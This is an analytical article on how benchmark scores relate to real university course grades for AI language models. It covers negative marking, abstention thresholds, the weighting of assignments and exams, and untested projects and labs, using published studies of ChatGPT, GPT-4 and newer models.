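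Even if the ranking of models stays stable, negative marking can lower a model's score enough for it to fail. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, ten of the 31 models scored at least 50% under number-right scoring, but only seven did under negative marking. Qwen3-235B Instruct fell from 52.5% to 38.1%.

The published scores can also be used to check whether rescoring is a good substitute for telling the model the rule. MMLU, a benchmark of college subjects, has four options per question, so the formula turns each number-right score into a prediction. The table shows some of the closest matches and the largest misses.

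| Model | Number-right score on MMLU | Prediction from the formula | Score when told about the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.2% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 84.4% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.7% | 82.3% | 76.7% |
| Command R+ | 75.1% | 66.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 58.5% | 79.6% |

For 22 of the 31 models, the prediction is within two percentage points of the actual score, about as close as one could hope for with 1,000 questions. The formula overestimates some models' scores and underestimates others'. Command R+ abstained more than any other model on all three benchmarks, and its score is five points below the prediction, as expected of a model that skips questions worth answering. Llama 3.1 405B is an odd case because the reworded number-right prompt alone raised its score from 68.9% to 79.4%. It probably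 had trouble with the original prompt rather than with the subject matter.

These results make the recalculated EPFL pass rate more credible, because on ordinary four-option questions with the standard deduction, most models scored about what they would have earned by answering every question. But GPT-4 was not among the 31 models, and the drop on the JEE Advanced questions shows that it could score lower than the formula predicts.

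### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Larger penalties make abstention more important, and the evidence on abstention is less favourable to the models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their work, again attributes unwarranted guessing to tests that reward accuracy alone. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The prompt gives a threshold t and tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t.

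This scoring rule is negative marking on a different scale. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A threshold of 50% is therefore equivalent to deducting one point for each wrong answer, a threshold of 75% to deducting three points, and a threshold of 90% to deducting nine.

The accompanying code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, puts 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models under different instructions about abstaining. According to Moon's (2026) summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, all four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each scored less than it would have by abstaining from every question. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right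 at the first threshold, and fewer than 90% at the second.

These results suggest that a model would lose marks unnecessarily in a course with severe penalties, even if the lecturer explained the rule. They don't imply that the same models would fail an exam that deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer, which is a far milder penalty.

Moon tested whether models respond to the threshold itself or only to the suggestion that they may abstain. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the models most students use. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

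With the added line, abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. Without the line it had plenty of room, but the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. In four larger or otherwise different models, which abstained on 38–66% of questions with the line, abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Some of the 12 versions also declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is consistent only if their estimate of their chance of being right had changed. These reversals affected up to 40% of the questions.

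The wording mattered much more than the threshold. When Moon described the same 75% rule as a deduction of three points, the models abstained on 24% of the questions. Two other paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. A line that allowed "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%. To find out how such a model would do in its exam, a university would have to use the wording of its own exam paper, and even then a small change to the instructions could change the result.

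The models' difficulty in judging their own answers is only part of the problem. In another test, Moon showed the models their own answer and the chance that it was correct, then asked whether to give it or abstain. The threshold still had almost no effect on the 12 versions' decisions. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did apply it to the chances Moon supplied, but when they had to judge their own answers, their abstention rate rose by only about three points as the threshold increased from 50% to 90%.

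Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested models on questions where abstaining was always right. They removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no valid option was left. A correct answer would have earned four points, a wrong one lost one point and an abstention earned nothing. Nine models still chose a wrong option 9.9% to 52.2% of the time.

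Lack of knowledge was not the main reason models picked wrong options when no option was right. Kim and Jung also looked only at questions that a model had always answered correctly when the right option was present. With that option removed, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference. This reflects less badly on the models than Moon's result, because any penalty makes abstaining the better choice once a model has detected that no option is right. The instructions mattered more, as Moon also found. On such questions, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option 23.5% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 12.8% of the time when the prompt also mentioned that there might be no valid option.

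Lecturers rarely leave out the right answer on purpose, but a model that makes a mistake in its working can easily get a result that is not on the list. A careful student who got such a result would check the calculation or leave the question blank. If the model picks the nearest option instead, its choice is about as likely to be right as a blind guess. On average, guessing this way loses no marks under the standard deduction but loses marks under a larger one.

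### When a student decides what to leave blank

A model's trouble with thresholds matters less if a student submits its answers and can leave out the doubtful ones. Even a student who knows nothing about the subject could ask the model the same question eight times, as Arora and colleagues did, and leave the question blank when too few of the answers agree. In a course with L = 1, the student might submit only answers that appear at least five times.

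Moon tested a more refined version of this idea. A program asked the model whether its answer was true. It then used questions with known solutions to convert the reply into a realistic chance that the answer was right, and submitted the answer only if that chance was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program submitted answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% of the questions, so the program scored considerably higher.

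The advantage depended on having suitable questions to learn from. When Moon adjusted the program on one set of trivia questions and used it on another with a threshold of 75%, it submitted too many wrong answers and did worse than if it had abstained on every question. When Moon swapped the two sets, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. A student with past papers and solutions from the same course would have better material for this than most researchers do, if the next exam resembles the old ones.

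## The mix of assignment and exam questions

A benchmark can give assignments and exams very different weights from the course. In the example from Borges and colleagues, half of the questions come from assignments, but exams carry 90% of the course grade. This difference matters more when the model is much better at one kind of question than the other.

### Two averages of the same scores

The pooled score P and the course score C are both weighted averages of the component scores sₖ. The course score uses the rubric's weights wₖ. If every question is worth the same, the pooled score instead uses qₖ, the share of the benchmark's questions that come from component k. The difference is therefore

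C − P = (w₁ − q₁)s₁ + (w₂ − q₂)s₂ + …

If a course has only assignments and exams, any weight that the exams gain is weight that the assignments lose, and the difference simplifies to

C − P = (exam weight − exam share of the questions) × (exam score − assignment score).

In the EPFL example, exams carry 90% of the course grade but make up 50% of the pooled questions. A model that scores 80% on assignments and 50% on exams has a pooled score of 65%. Its course score is (0.9 − 0.5) × (80 − 50) = 12 points lower, at 53%. The model would pass on either score if the pass mark were 50%, but with a pass mark of 60% it would pass on the pooled score and fail the course. Collecting more questions in the same proportions would not narrow the gap.

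The error changes direction if the model is better at exams. With 50% on assignments and 80% on exams, the pooled score is still 65%, but the course score is 77%. There is no error if the assignment and exam scores are equal, or if the questions are split in the same proportions as the course weights.

With three or more components, it helps to add up how much weight has to move to turn one set of proportions into the other:

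D = ½(|w₁ − q₁| + |w₂ − q₂| + …).

The half is there because each bit of weight appears twice in the sum, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The gap between C and P equals D times the difference between two averages: the model's average score on the components that gain weight and its average on those that lose it. Both averages must be somewhere between the model's lowest and highest component scores, so

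|C − P| ≤ D × (highest component score − lowest component score).

For the EPFL example, D is 0.4, so the gap can be at most 40 points. A model with full marks on assignments and none on exams would reach that limit, with a pooled score of 50% and a course score of 10%.

A model with a pooled score of 65% on an even mix of assignment and exam questions could have an exam score anywhere from 30% to 100%, and so a course score anywhere from 37% to 93%. But its course score would fall below 50% only if it did more than 37.5 points worse on exams than on assignments, which is a large gap. With a pooled score of 55%, a gap of more than 12.5 points would be enough.

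### How courses divide the grade

Giving exams 90% of the grade is unusual at the one university for which there is good evidence. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the grade weights from 36,357 course syllabi at a large public university in the American Midwest (*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*). On 525 syllabi that people had also read, the model's figure for the weight of unsupervised work was off by 6.3 percentage points on average.

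In 2019, unsupervised work made up 52.6% of the grade on average, weighted by course enrolment. Only 14 of the 1,391 courses in the main sample gave it less than 10% of the grade. Unsupervised work includes essays, most project work and take-home exams as well as weekly assignments. The archive has few syllabi from some large programmes, including computer science.

With those average weights, the model that scores 80% on assignments and 50% on exams would have a course score of 66%, almost the same as its pooled score from an even mix. But the weights varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The model would score 57% in a course where the assignment weight is one standard deviation below average, and 75% where it is one above. An even mix can therefore give about the right score for a university as a whole but still misjudge whether the model would pass many individual courses.

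Weights also change over time. Before the pandemic, the typical student took courses in which unsupervised work counted for half of the grade or less. That share rose to nearly 100% in the 2020–21 academic year and has been between 50% and 63% since the release of ChatGPT. Researchers who collect several years of questions from a course may find that no single rubric applied to all of them, so they have to say which year's grade they are estimating.

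### ChatGPT in a physics course

In an early study, *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on material from a first-year physics course at Michigan State University. The course had four components, including clicker questions, which are short questions that students answer electronically during a lecture. Kortemeyer scored each component by its own rules and applied the course's weights to the results.

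| Component | Questions | Rules | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 76 | Several attempts, usually five, with hints in between | 55% | 20% |
| Clicker questions | 12 | Full marks if right, 60% if wrong | 93% | 5% |
| Programming | 1 exercise | Corrections allowed, 20% bonus for adding a graph | 120% | 5% |
| Exam | 30 | First answer only, no hints | 47% | 70% |

ChatGPT got 10 of the 12 clicker questions right (83%), and participation credit raised its score to 93%. In the programming exercise, it had to simulate a charged particle moving between two others. The force in its first program pointed the wrong way, but ChatGPT fixed this after one comment and then added the graph for the bonus.

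The course score is

0.20 × 55 + 0.05 × 93 + 0.05 × 120 + 0.70 × 47 = 54.55%.

ChatGPT earned a grade of 1.5 on a 0-to-4 scale, enough for course credit but below the average needed to graduate. If only exams had counted, it would have received a 1.0.

The other components added about 7.5 points to the exam score of 47%, and nearly half of those points came from the programming exercise. Homework had four times the weight of programming but added only 1.6 points, because ChatGPT did not score much higher on homework than on the exam. A component with a small weight can matter more than a larger one if the model's score on it is extreme. The extreme score in this case came from a single exercise, which is a weak basis for even 5% of a grade.

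A benchmark would have pooled the questions and counted each one equally. ChatGPT solved about 42 homework problems, 10 clicker questions, the programming exercise and 14 exam questions, or 67 of 119 (56%). That is less than two points from the course score, even though the question counts are a poor match for the grading weights. Homework provides 64% of the questions but 20% of the grade, while the exam provides 25% of the questions but 70% of the grade. If ChatGPT had earned the same four component scores but on different components, the gap could have been as large as 26 points.

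The two scores are close partly because ChatGPT did about equally badly on homework and on the exam, and partly because several errors cancel:

- Moving weight from homework to the exam lowers the score by 3.8 points.
- Moving weight from clicker questions to the exam lowers it by 1.9 points.
- Giving the programming exercise its full 5% raises it by 2.2 points.
- Adding the clicker credit for wrong answers and the programming bonus raises it by 1.5 points.

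The last of these is unrelated to weights. The formula for C − P assumes that a component has the same score in the benchmark as in the course, but a count of right answers leaves out penalties, bonuses and participation credit.

The pooled score might overstate a different model's course score. If ChatGPT had solved 90% of the homework and scored the same on everything else, its pooled score would have been about 78% and its course score only 62%.

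### Assignment and exam scores in other courses

The EPFL scores may be too high or too low, depending on whether models tend to do better on assignments or on exams. Few studies report the two separately for the same course.

Two of them used a second-year programming course at McGill University in Montreal, which teaches the language OCaml. In *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early ChatGPT did all ten homework assignments, worth 30% of the grade, as well as a midterm worth 20% and a final exam worth 50%. Without help, it averaged about 64% on the homework and earned 93.5 of the 140 points listed for the final, or 67%. (The paper's own summary puts the final at 64.4%, and its figures for the midterm don't add up.)

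The follow-up, *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026), tested nine newer models. GPT-4o reached the top level of the marking guide on 69.8% of the homework tasks and 58.4% of 50 conceptual questions, some from exams and some from exam preparation. These percentages are shares of top-level answers rather than marks, and the conceptual questions leave out the coding part of the exams, so they give only a rough idea of the difference between homework and exam performance.

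The table shows what each pair of scores would mean in the EPFL example, where the exam's share rises from 50% to 90%.

| Study | Model | Assignments | Exams | Change from pooled score to course score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kortemeyer | ChatGPT, January 2023 | 55% | 47% | −3 points |
| Geng and colleagues | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 64% | 67% | +1 point |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 58.4% | −5 points |

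These changes are far smaller than the 12 points in the worked example, let alone the maximum of 40. *The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) reports scores of 90.4% on homework and 89.7% on exams in a control systems course at the University of Illinois, so the mix of the two would make almost no difference there.

Other studies can't settle the matter. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) covers the take-home exams of an algorithms course but not its in-person written exams. White, Balart and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems*, report that ChatGPT earned 42% and 52% on two fluid mechanics midterms and 70% on a writing assignment in an introduction to civil engineering. This large difference could be due to the subject as easily as to the type of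 assessment. ChatGPT also could not see the figures in the first midterm.

With a drop of three to five points, GPT-4 would still have passed fewer courses at EPFL. In five of the 31 courses where it reached 50% on multiple-choice questions, it scored below 55%. If every course had an even mix of questions and the 10/90 weights, a drop of three points would leave 28 passes and a drop of five would leave 26. The standard deduction for four-option questions had a larger effect.

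Even this estimate may be too high. Four of the five courses are online, and Borges and colleagues note that online courses usually have no supervised in-person exam, so a 90% weight on exams is less plausible for them. If GPT-4 still passed those four, it would fail at most one more course.

If a model scores at least 90% on both assignments and exams, the EPFL weights can change its result by at most four points. If only its assignment score is that high, the weights can change the result by more.

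When a lecturer grades students relative to one another, the mix of homework and exam questions can also matter even if an AI scores about the same on both. ChatGPT's scores on the McGill homework and final exam were nearly equal, but it ranked 271st of 314 on the homework and 170th on the final. Most students did better than 64% on the homework, where they had time and could test their code. Moving weight from the homework to the exam would have helped ChatGPT in such a course, even though its percentage would hardly have changed.

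### Questions that are worth different amounts

Weighting the components correctly won't produce an accurate course grade if the scores within them are wrong. A benchmark usually gives every question one point, but a lecturer may give one exam question 8 points and another 40.

The McGill final had eight questions. ChatGPT earned 35 of 40 points on the largest, about functions that take other functions as input, and none of the 8 points on the smallest, about substitution. Its score was 67% by points, but would have been 56% if each question had counted equally. The score by points was higher because ChatGPT did well on the coding questions, which carried more points, and badly on the conceptual ones.

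The effect on the homework was the opposite. Each of the ten assignments was worth 3% of the grade, however many questions it contained. The average over assignments is the 64% above, but the average over all 31 questions is 68%. ChatGPT got every question right on an assignment with four questions, but scored zero on an assignment with only two.

Researchers partly decide what counts as one question. Geng and colleagues divided the ten assignments from autumn 2022 into 31 questions, while Zhang and colleagues divided them into 53 tasks. The sixth assignment, on data transformations, has 4 of the 31 questions but 13 of the 53 tasks. It therefore makes up 13% of the homework score by the first count and 25% by the second, compared with 10% in the course.

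### Topics with more surviving questions

The proportions of topics can be wrong for a similar reason. Lecturers keep more questions on some topics than on others, and the EPFL researchers' filters may not have removed the same share from every topic.

Suppose the exam in the hypothetical thermodynamics course has 20 questions on engine cycles and 20 on the properties of gases. The researchers drop 15 of the engine questions because they include diagrams. A model that gets 40% of the engine questions and 80% of the gas questions right should score 60% on the full exam, but it scores 72% on the 25 questions that remain. With the exam worth half of the grade, dropping the questions adds six points to the estimated course score. Correcting the balance between assignments and exams would not remove this error.

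On Kortemeyer's homework, ChatGPT solved 68% of the problems on thermodynamics, 62% on capacitors, 48% on trajectories and friction, and 36% on special relativity. Kortemeyer attributed the differences mainly to the mathematics, because ChatGPT had trouble with square roots. The estimated course score would have been 57% if only the thermodynamics homework had been available and 51% if only the relativity homework had been.

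### Reweighting a small number of exam questions

If researchers know which component each question came from, they can correct for the mix by calculating a score for each component and applying the course's weights. This removes the systematic error but can make the result less precise, because most of the grade may depend on a small part of the benchmark.

If the n questions from a component are a random sample of those the course might ask, the standard error of the course score is

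√(w₁²s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + w₂²s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ + …).

For the model with 80% on assignments and 50% on exams, 50 questions of each type give a pooled score with a standard error of 4.5 points. Weighting assignments at 10% and exams at 90% gives a course score with a standard error of 6.4 points. If the benchmark had 90 assignment questions and 10 exam questions, the standard error of the course score would be 14 points, so an estimate of 53% would be weak evidence of whether the model would pass.

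The physics course has the same problem to a lesser degree. One more correct answer on the exam would have raised ChatGPT's course score by 2.3 points, while one more solved homework problem would have raised it by about a quarter of a point. The 30 exam questions alone give the course score a standard error of about 6.4 points. The decimal places in 54.55% are therefore not meaningful, and another exam of the same difficulty could have changed even the half-grade difference between 1.0 and 1.5.

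## Labs, projects and questions with figures

If a project or lab score is missing, no weighting of the other components can replace it, but their scores can still show the lowest and highest possible course score.

Suppose a course has an exam worth 70% of the grade and a project worth 30%, and GPT-4 gets 65.8% on the exam, the same as its average over all the EPFL questions. GPT-4 then earns 0.7 × 65.8 = 46.1 points from the exam. The project can add from 0 to 30 points, so the course score is between 46.1% and 76.1%.

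If the untested components have a total weight of w and the model averages s on everything else, the limits are

(1 − w)s ≤ C ≤ (1 − w)s + w.

The range is always w wide, because a better exam score moves both ends up by the same amount.

To reach a pass mark of m, the model needs a project score of at least

(m − (1 − w)s) / w.

With 65.8% on the exam, GPT-4 needs 13% on the project to pass if the pass mark is 50%, 46% if it is 60%, and 80% if it is 70%. A hasty project would probably be enough at the 50% pass mark, while the 70% mark requires a very good one.

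The exam score alone can also decide whether a model passes the course. With a pass mark of 50% and a project worth 30%, a model that scores at least 71.4% on the exam passes without a project, and one that scores below 28.6% fails even with a perfect project. GPT-4's multiple-choice scores at EPFL reached 70% in 14 of 35 courses and were never below 35.6%. If every course had such a project, these scores would guarantee a pass in at most 14 courses and a fail in none. The result would depend on the project in at least 21 courses, but in the 17 where GPT-4 scored between 50% and 70%, a project score of 50% would be enough to pass.

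Including projects could raise or lower the pass rate. Estimating a course score from the questions alone amounts to giving the project the same score, s, as the questions. If the project has weight w and its true score is t, including it changes the course score by w(t − s), which can be positive. For example, if the project counts for 30% of the grade, a model with 45% on the exam and 64% on the project would have a course score of 50.7% and pass.

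### When students must pass the project

If students also need at least half of the project marks, GPT-4, which scored 65.8% on the exam, would need 50% on the project instead of 13%. No exam score would then be enough to show that the model passes the course, though a score too low for a perfect project to offset would still show that it fails.

Some rubrics consist almost entirely of hurdles, requirements that a student must meet to earn a grade. An older version of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's aerospace control course guaranteed a B to students who met every requirement on a list. Staff gave each design project one of three grades, and they distinguished between grades above a B only at the end of the semester, when they looked at the student's whole portfolio. A model could average 95% on written questions in such a course and still lose the guaranteed B by missing one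 requirement.

A course can also drop the component that a benchmark covers. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an introductory course at the University of Washington Bothell in which the midterm and the final each carried 20% of the grade in 2023. The 2026 version has in-class exercises, weekly projects and a team project worth 40%, but no exams, so a benchmark made from the old exam questions would no longer cover any of the grade.

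### A control course with three projects

Puthumanaillam and colleagues report project scores as well as homework and exam scores, so their study shows how much the projects changed the result. In autumn 2024 they gave the free version of ChatGPT about 115 pieces of work from a third-year course in aerospace control systems. Each of the three projects required Python code to control a simulated system and a technical report on the results.

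| Component | Weight | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 30% | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.24% | 84.99% |

These weights reproduce both totals to two decimal places. They also match the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's syllabuses from before and after the study, *AE 353* (2022) and *AE 353* (2026), which give 20% to homework, 30% to two midterms, 30% to projects and 20% to the final exam. The 2024 course website lists the same professor.

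On homework and exams alone, ChatGPT would have averaged 89.9% and the class 86.7%. With projects included, ChatGPT trails the class by almost three points. Its lead disappears once projects count for more than about 16% of the grade, if the ratio of homework to exams stays the same.

If researchers had tested ChatGPT only on the homework and exams, it would have had 62.9 points, and its total with the projects could have been anything up to 92.9. The syllabuses give an F only for scores below 60%, so the researchers would have known that ChatGPT passed. They would not have known where its grade fell between a D and an A, or whether it did better or worse than the average student.

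For the scores in the table, ChatGPT had the relevant lecture notes and more than one attempt. On homework, it could use the automatic grader's feedback to correct its answers. On exams, the researchers asked follow-up questions that prompted it to check its mathematics, which is help that students don't get in an exam. With a single attempt at each typed question and no notes, it scored about five points lower on homework and three points lower on exams and projects. Its course score would then have been about 79%, which is a C+ instead of a B.

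The notes and extra attempts raised the project scores only slightly. ChatGPT's code scored 56.2% on the first attempt and 58.5% with all the help, and its reports rose from 62.8% to 65.8%. The code worked at a basic level but was weak on combining parts into a system, handling errors and optimising the controller. The reports described methods and results fairly well but gave poor reasons for design choices. They also contained suspiciously precise numbers with no justification, and advanced concepts that the course didn't teach.

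The overall project score fits a split of 20% for code and 80% for the report (0.2 × 58.5 + 0.8 × 65.8 = 64.34), so coding, ChatGPT's weaker skill, seems to have counted for little. If code had carried 80% of the marks instead, the project score would have been 60%, and the course score would have dropped by a little more than one point.

ChatGPT's B does not mean that a student could rely on it exclusively and get a B, although the university's news article on the study, Larson's *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* (2025), reports that conclusion. Under the 2022 syllabus, students sit the midterms in person, on paper and without computational tools, and the final is also in person. A student could hand in ChatGPT's homework and projects, which would earn 37.4 of the 50 points for those components. The average student earned 42.6, and nearly all of the difference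 came from the projects. A student who handed in ChatGPT's work would still have needed 45% on the exams, without ChatGPT, to pass.

### Eight projects in a Python course

ChatGPT's projects at Illinois were all middling on average, but a model can also do some projects perfectly and others badly. Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, tested GPT-4 on three Python courses. One of them, Practical Programming with Python, bases about 80% of the grade on eight projects, in which students write programs that an automatic grader checks. Students can use the grader's feedback to improve their work until the deadline, so the researchers let GPT-4 do the same.

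GPT-4 earned 545 of the 760 project points on its first submissions (71.7%) and 634 after corrections (83.4%). It got 79% on the course's multiple-choice tests, slightly below its corrected project score. Savelka and colleagues concluded that 83.4% would almost certainly be enough for a student to pass, unless the course set a minimum for every project.

The course had set such a minimum a few months earlier. Much the same research group tested GPT-3.5 on the same material in *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023), which reports that the course required 75% overall and at least 70% in each of the eight units. The test counts for 20% of a unit. The project and a written reflection make up the other 80%, with five points for the reflection, which the researchers assumed a model would earn easily.

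According to the later paper, the course has no stable grading scheme, so GPT-4 might have been graded under different rules. Under the earlier rules, its marks would have given these results.

| Unit | Project, out of 95 | Test | Unit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 95 | 10/12 | 96.7% |
| Control flow | 68 | 10/11 | 76.6% |
| Data structures | 95 | 10/14 | 94.3% |
| Object-oriented programming | 95 | 11/11 | 100% |
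| Software development | 42 | 10/10 | 57.6% |
| Data manipulation | 95 | 8/13 | 92.3% |
| Web scraping and documents | 75 | 3/5 | 76.0% |
| Data analysis | 69 | 2/5 | 67.2% |

The software development score, for instance, is 0.8 × (42 + 5) + 0.2 × 100 = 57.6%. GPT-4 averages 82.6% over the units, which is above 75%, but it fails the course because it scored below 70% in two units.

Neither failure would have been hard to avoid. In data analysis, one more correct answer on the five-question test would have raised the unit score to 71.2%. In software development, GPT-4 was 15.5 project points short. The researchers had skipped two tasks in that project, worth 24 points together, because they involved moving files and using the command line, and GPT-4 had no tools for doing either. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to files and a command line, can now do both. The failure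 therefore reflects the 2023 test set-up as much as GPT-4's programming.

GPT-4 lost other points for reasons that would not trouble most students. One style checker flagged lines of more than 79 characters, and GPT-4 never managed to break up a piece of text that made one line 81 characters long. It also failed a task whose data file was too big to paste into the prompt. A student would have opened the file to see how it was organised. GPT-4 solved the task when the researchers pasted in a few sample records.

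Multiple-choice questions alone would have given almost no information about GPT-4's performance in this course. It scored 79% on the tests, which is worth 15.8 points if tests carry 20% of the grade, so its course score could have been anywhere from 15.8% to 95.8%.

The other two Python courses show that hurdles don't always matter. Students in each course must score at least 70% on each of five multiple-choice tests. GPT-3.5 failed both courses, but GPT-4 cleared every hurdle, with a lowest score of 77.1% across the ten tests.

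### Data science projects in 2026

The Illinois and Python results are for old models. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) has more recent evidence on an assignment for upper-year undergraduates at the University of Toronto. Students choose a dataset from the city's open data site, write programs to download, clean and check it, and present their findings in a short paper with graphs and references. Anyone who runs the programs should be able to reproduce the paper.

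The marking guide has 17 categories and 45 points, and a student needs 80% for an A−. Seven models each produced five projects.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59% |
| Llama 4 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 32% |

GPT-5.2 scored 50 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, and the best models are at the level of a good student. The ranking of the models is less certain, since five projects per model is a small sample and Gemini 3 Pro scored well below Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Pro needed more retries to finish its projects.

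The models also had an easier task than the students. Hughes and Alexander split the work into separate steps for the models and offered them a handful of datasets, whereas students had to plan the project themselves and could choose from the whole site. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked the projects. A mark of 85% under these conditions is weaker evidence about a course grade than the same mark from a lecturer for a project that the model had planned alone.

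The models did best where they could follow a template, such as when writing a title or tests for the data. They lost more marks on the abstract and on explaining how something in the real world became an entry in the dataset. No model, including Claude Opus 4.6, got full marks for the abstract. Hughes and Alexander found that the prose was competent and used the right words but gave little information. Some models produced broken references, with question marks in place of the publication details.

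How many marks a model loses for this weakness depends on the marking guide. Only 10 of the 45 points in Toronto are for analysis, so a project with no marks for analysis and full marks for everything else would score 78%, just below an A−. The Illinois projects place more emphasis on a controller that works well and a report that justifies its design. A model could therefore score higher in Toronto than in Illinois without being any better at that kind of reasoning.

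Projects are probably still harder for models than exams, but by less than they used to be. At Illinois, ChatGPT scored 25 points lower on projects than on exams. The best recent models score 80–100% on many sets of written questions and 82–85% on the Toronto projects. These recent results come from different courses, so they give only a rough estimate of the gap. A better comparison would test one current model on the exams and projects of the same course, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

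Under the Illinois weights, ChatGPT would have needed 73.5% on the projects to match the class average, given the same homework and exam scores. With 82–85% on the projects, its course score would have been about 88%, three points above the class average instead of below it, though the projects would still have lowered its grade.

### Work that needs a person in the room

For the Illinois, Python and Toronto projects, students submit files (programs, data and a report), all of which a language model can produce. Many engineering courses also grade work that involves equipment, other people or a conversation with the examiner.

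In one engineering course at Brigham Young University, students work in small teams to design, build and fly a powered model aircraft. An AI model could help with the aerodynamic calculations, choose a motor and write up the flight tests, but a person has to build and fly the aircraft. The Illinois course had no team assignments, according to Larson, so ChatGPT's project score doesn't show how it would do on a team.

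Lab work can carry as much weight as projects. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *ECE 486 Course Policy*, for another control course, gives 30% of the grade to the lab and 5% to class participation. Even if written questions could test the other 65%, a model that scored 90% on them could have a course score anywhere from 58.5% to 93.5%, depending on its lab and participation marks.

There is little direct evidence on how models would do in the lab component of a course. In the broadest comparison of assessment types, *ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment*, Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT existing tasks from ten subjects at seven Australian universities. It passed some subjects and did very well on some types of assessment, typically with little change to the wording of the task. A year later, Nikolic, Sandison and colleagues repeated the study with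 newer tools in *ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, SciSpace and Wolfram versus Higher Education Assessments*.

The tasks included quizzes, calculations, programming, oral assessments and several kinds of writing, including writing about experiments. The two studies are therefore relevant to lab reports, but they can only show whether a text-based model can write up an experiment, not whether it could have wired the circuit or noticed a loose sensor. Because the results were mixed, a model's score on some other type of assessment can't be used to narrow a course's range.

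Suppose the lab in the hypothetical thermodynamics course is worth 30% of the grade, with 10 points for carrying out the experiment and 20 for the report. A model on its own would get none of the 10 points. It would also have no measurements to report, so it would have to invent them, and a marker who knows the equipment might well notice.

A student who goes to the lab doesn't have that problem. The thermodynamics student who scored 60% in the lab would have earned 6 of the 10 points for bench work and 12 of the 20 for the report. If a model used the student's real measurements to write a report worth 75%, the lab mark would rise from 18 points to 21. Requiring attendance stops a model from earning the bench points but not the report points.

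A viva, an oral exam in which students defend their own work, can help guard against reports or programs written by AI. The 2026 syllabus for the Illinois control course requires students to answer any questions the instructor asks about their submitted work, and the answers may affect their grade. A student who handed in ChatGPT's project could lose marks for failing to explain it, even if the project was good. The rule only helps if the instructor asks questions, which takes a lot of time in a large class with three projects per student.

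The Bothell course, by contrast, expects students to use AI in all their work. AI may write the code, but students must write their reflections in their own voice. A model's ability to do the team project, worth 40% of the grade, therefore no longer raises a concern about cheating. The grade is meant to measure what students achieve with the model, which the model's score alone would not show.

### Questions with figures

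A benchmark can also leave out part of a component it covers, as the EPFL study did with exam questions that had figures. The formula for a missing component applies here too. If figure questions carry a share f of the exam marks and the model scores s on the text questions, its exam score is between (1 − f)s and (1 − f)s + f. Borges and colleagues do not say how much of the 57% of material they dropped had figures. If all of it did, and every question had the same weight, GPT-4's 65.8% could have become anything from 28.3% to 85.3%. The real range must be narrower, because some of the dropped questions were duplicates or had no solution.

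Borges and colleagues thought that leaving out questions with figures had probably raised the models' scores, because models at the time were worse with images than with text. The increase equals the share of marks for figure questions multiplied by the difference between the model's scores on text and figure questions. If figure questions carry a quarter of the marks, a model that scores 65.8% on text questions and 40% on figure questions would score 59.4% on the full exam, more than six points below its text score. A model that scores 95% on text questions and 90% on figure questions would lose just over one point.

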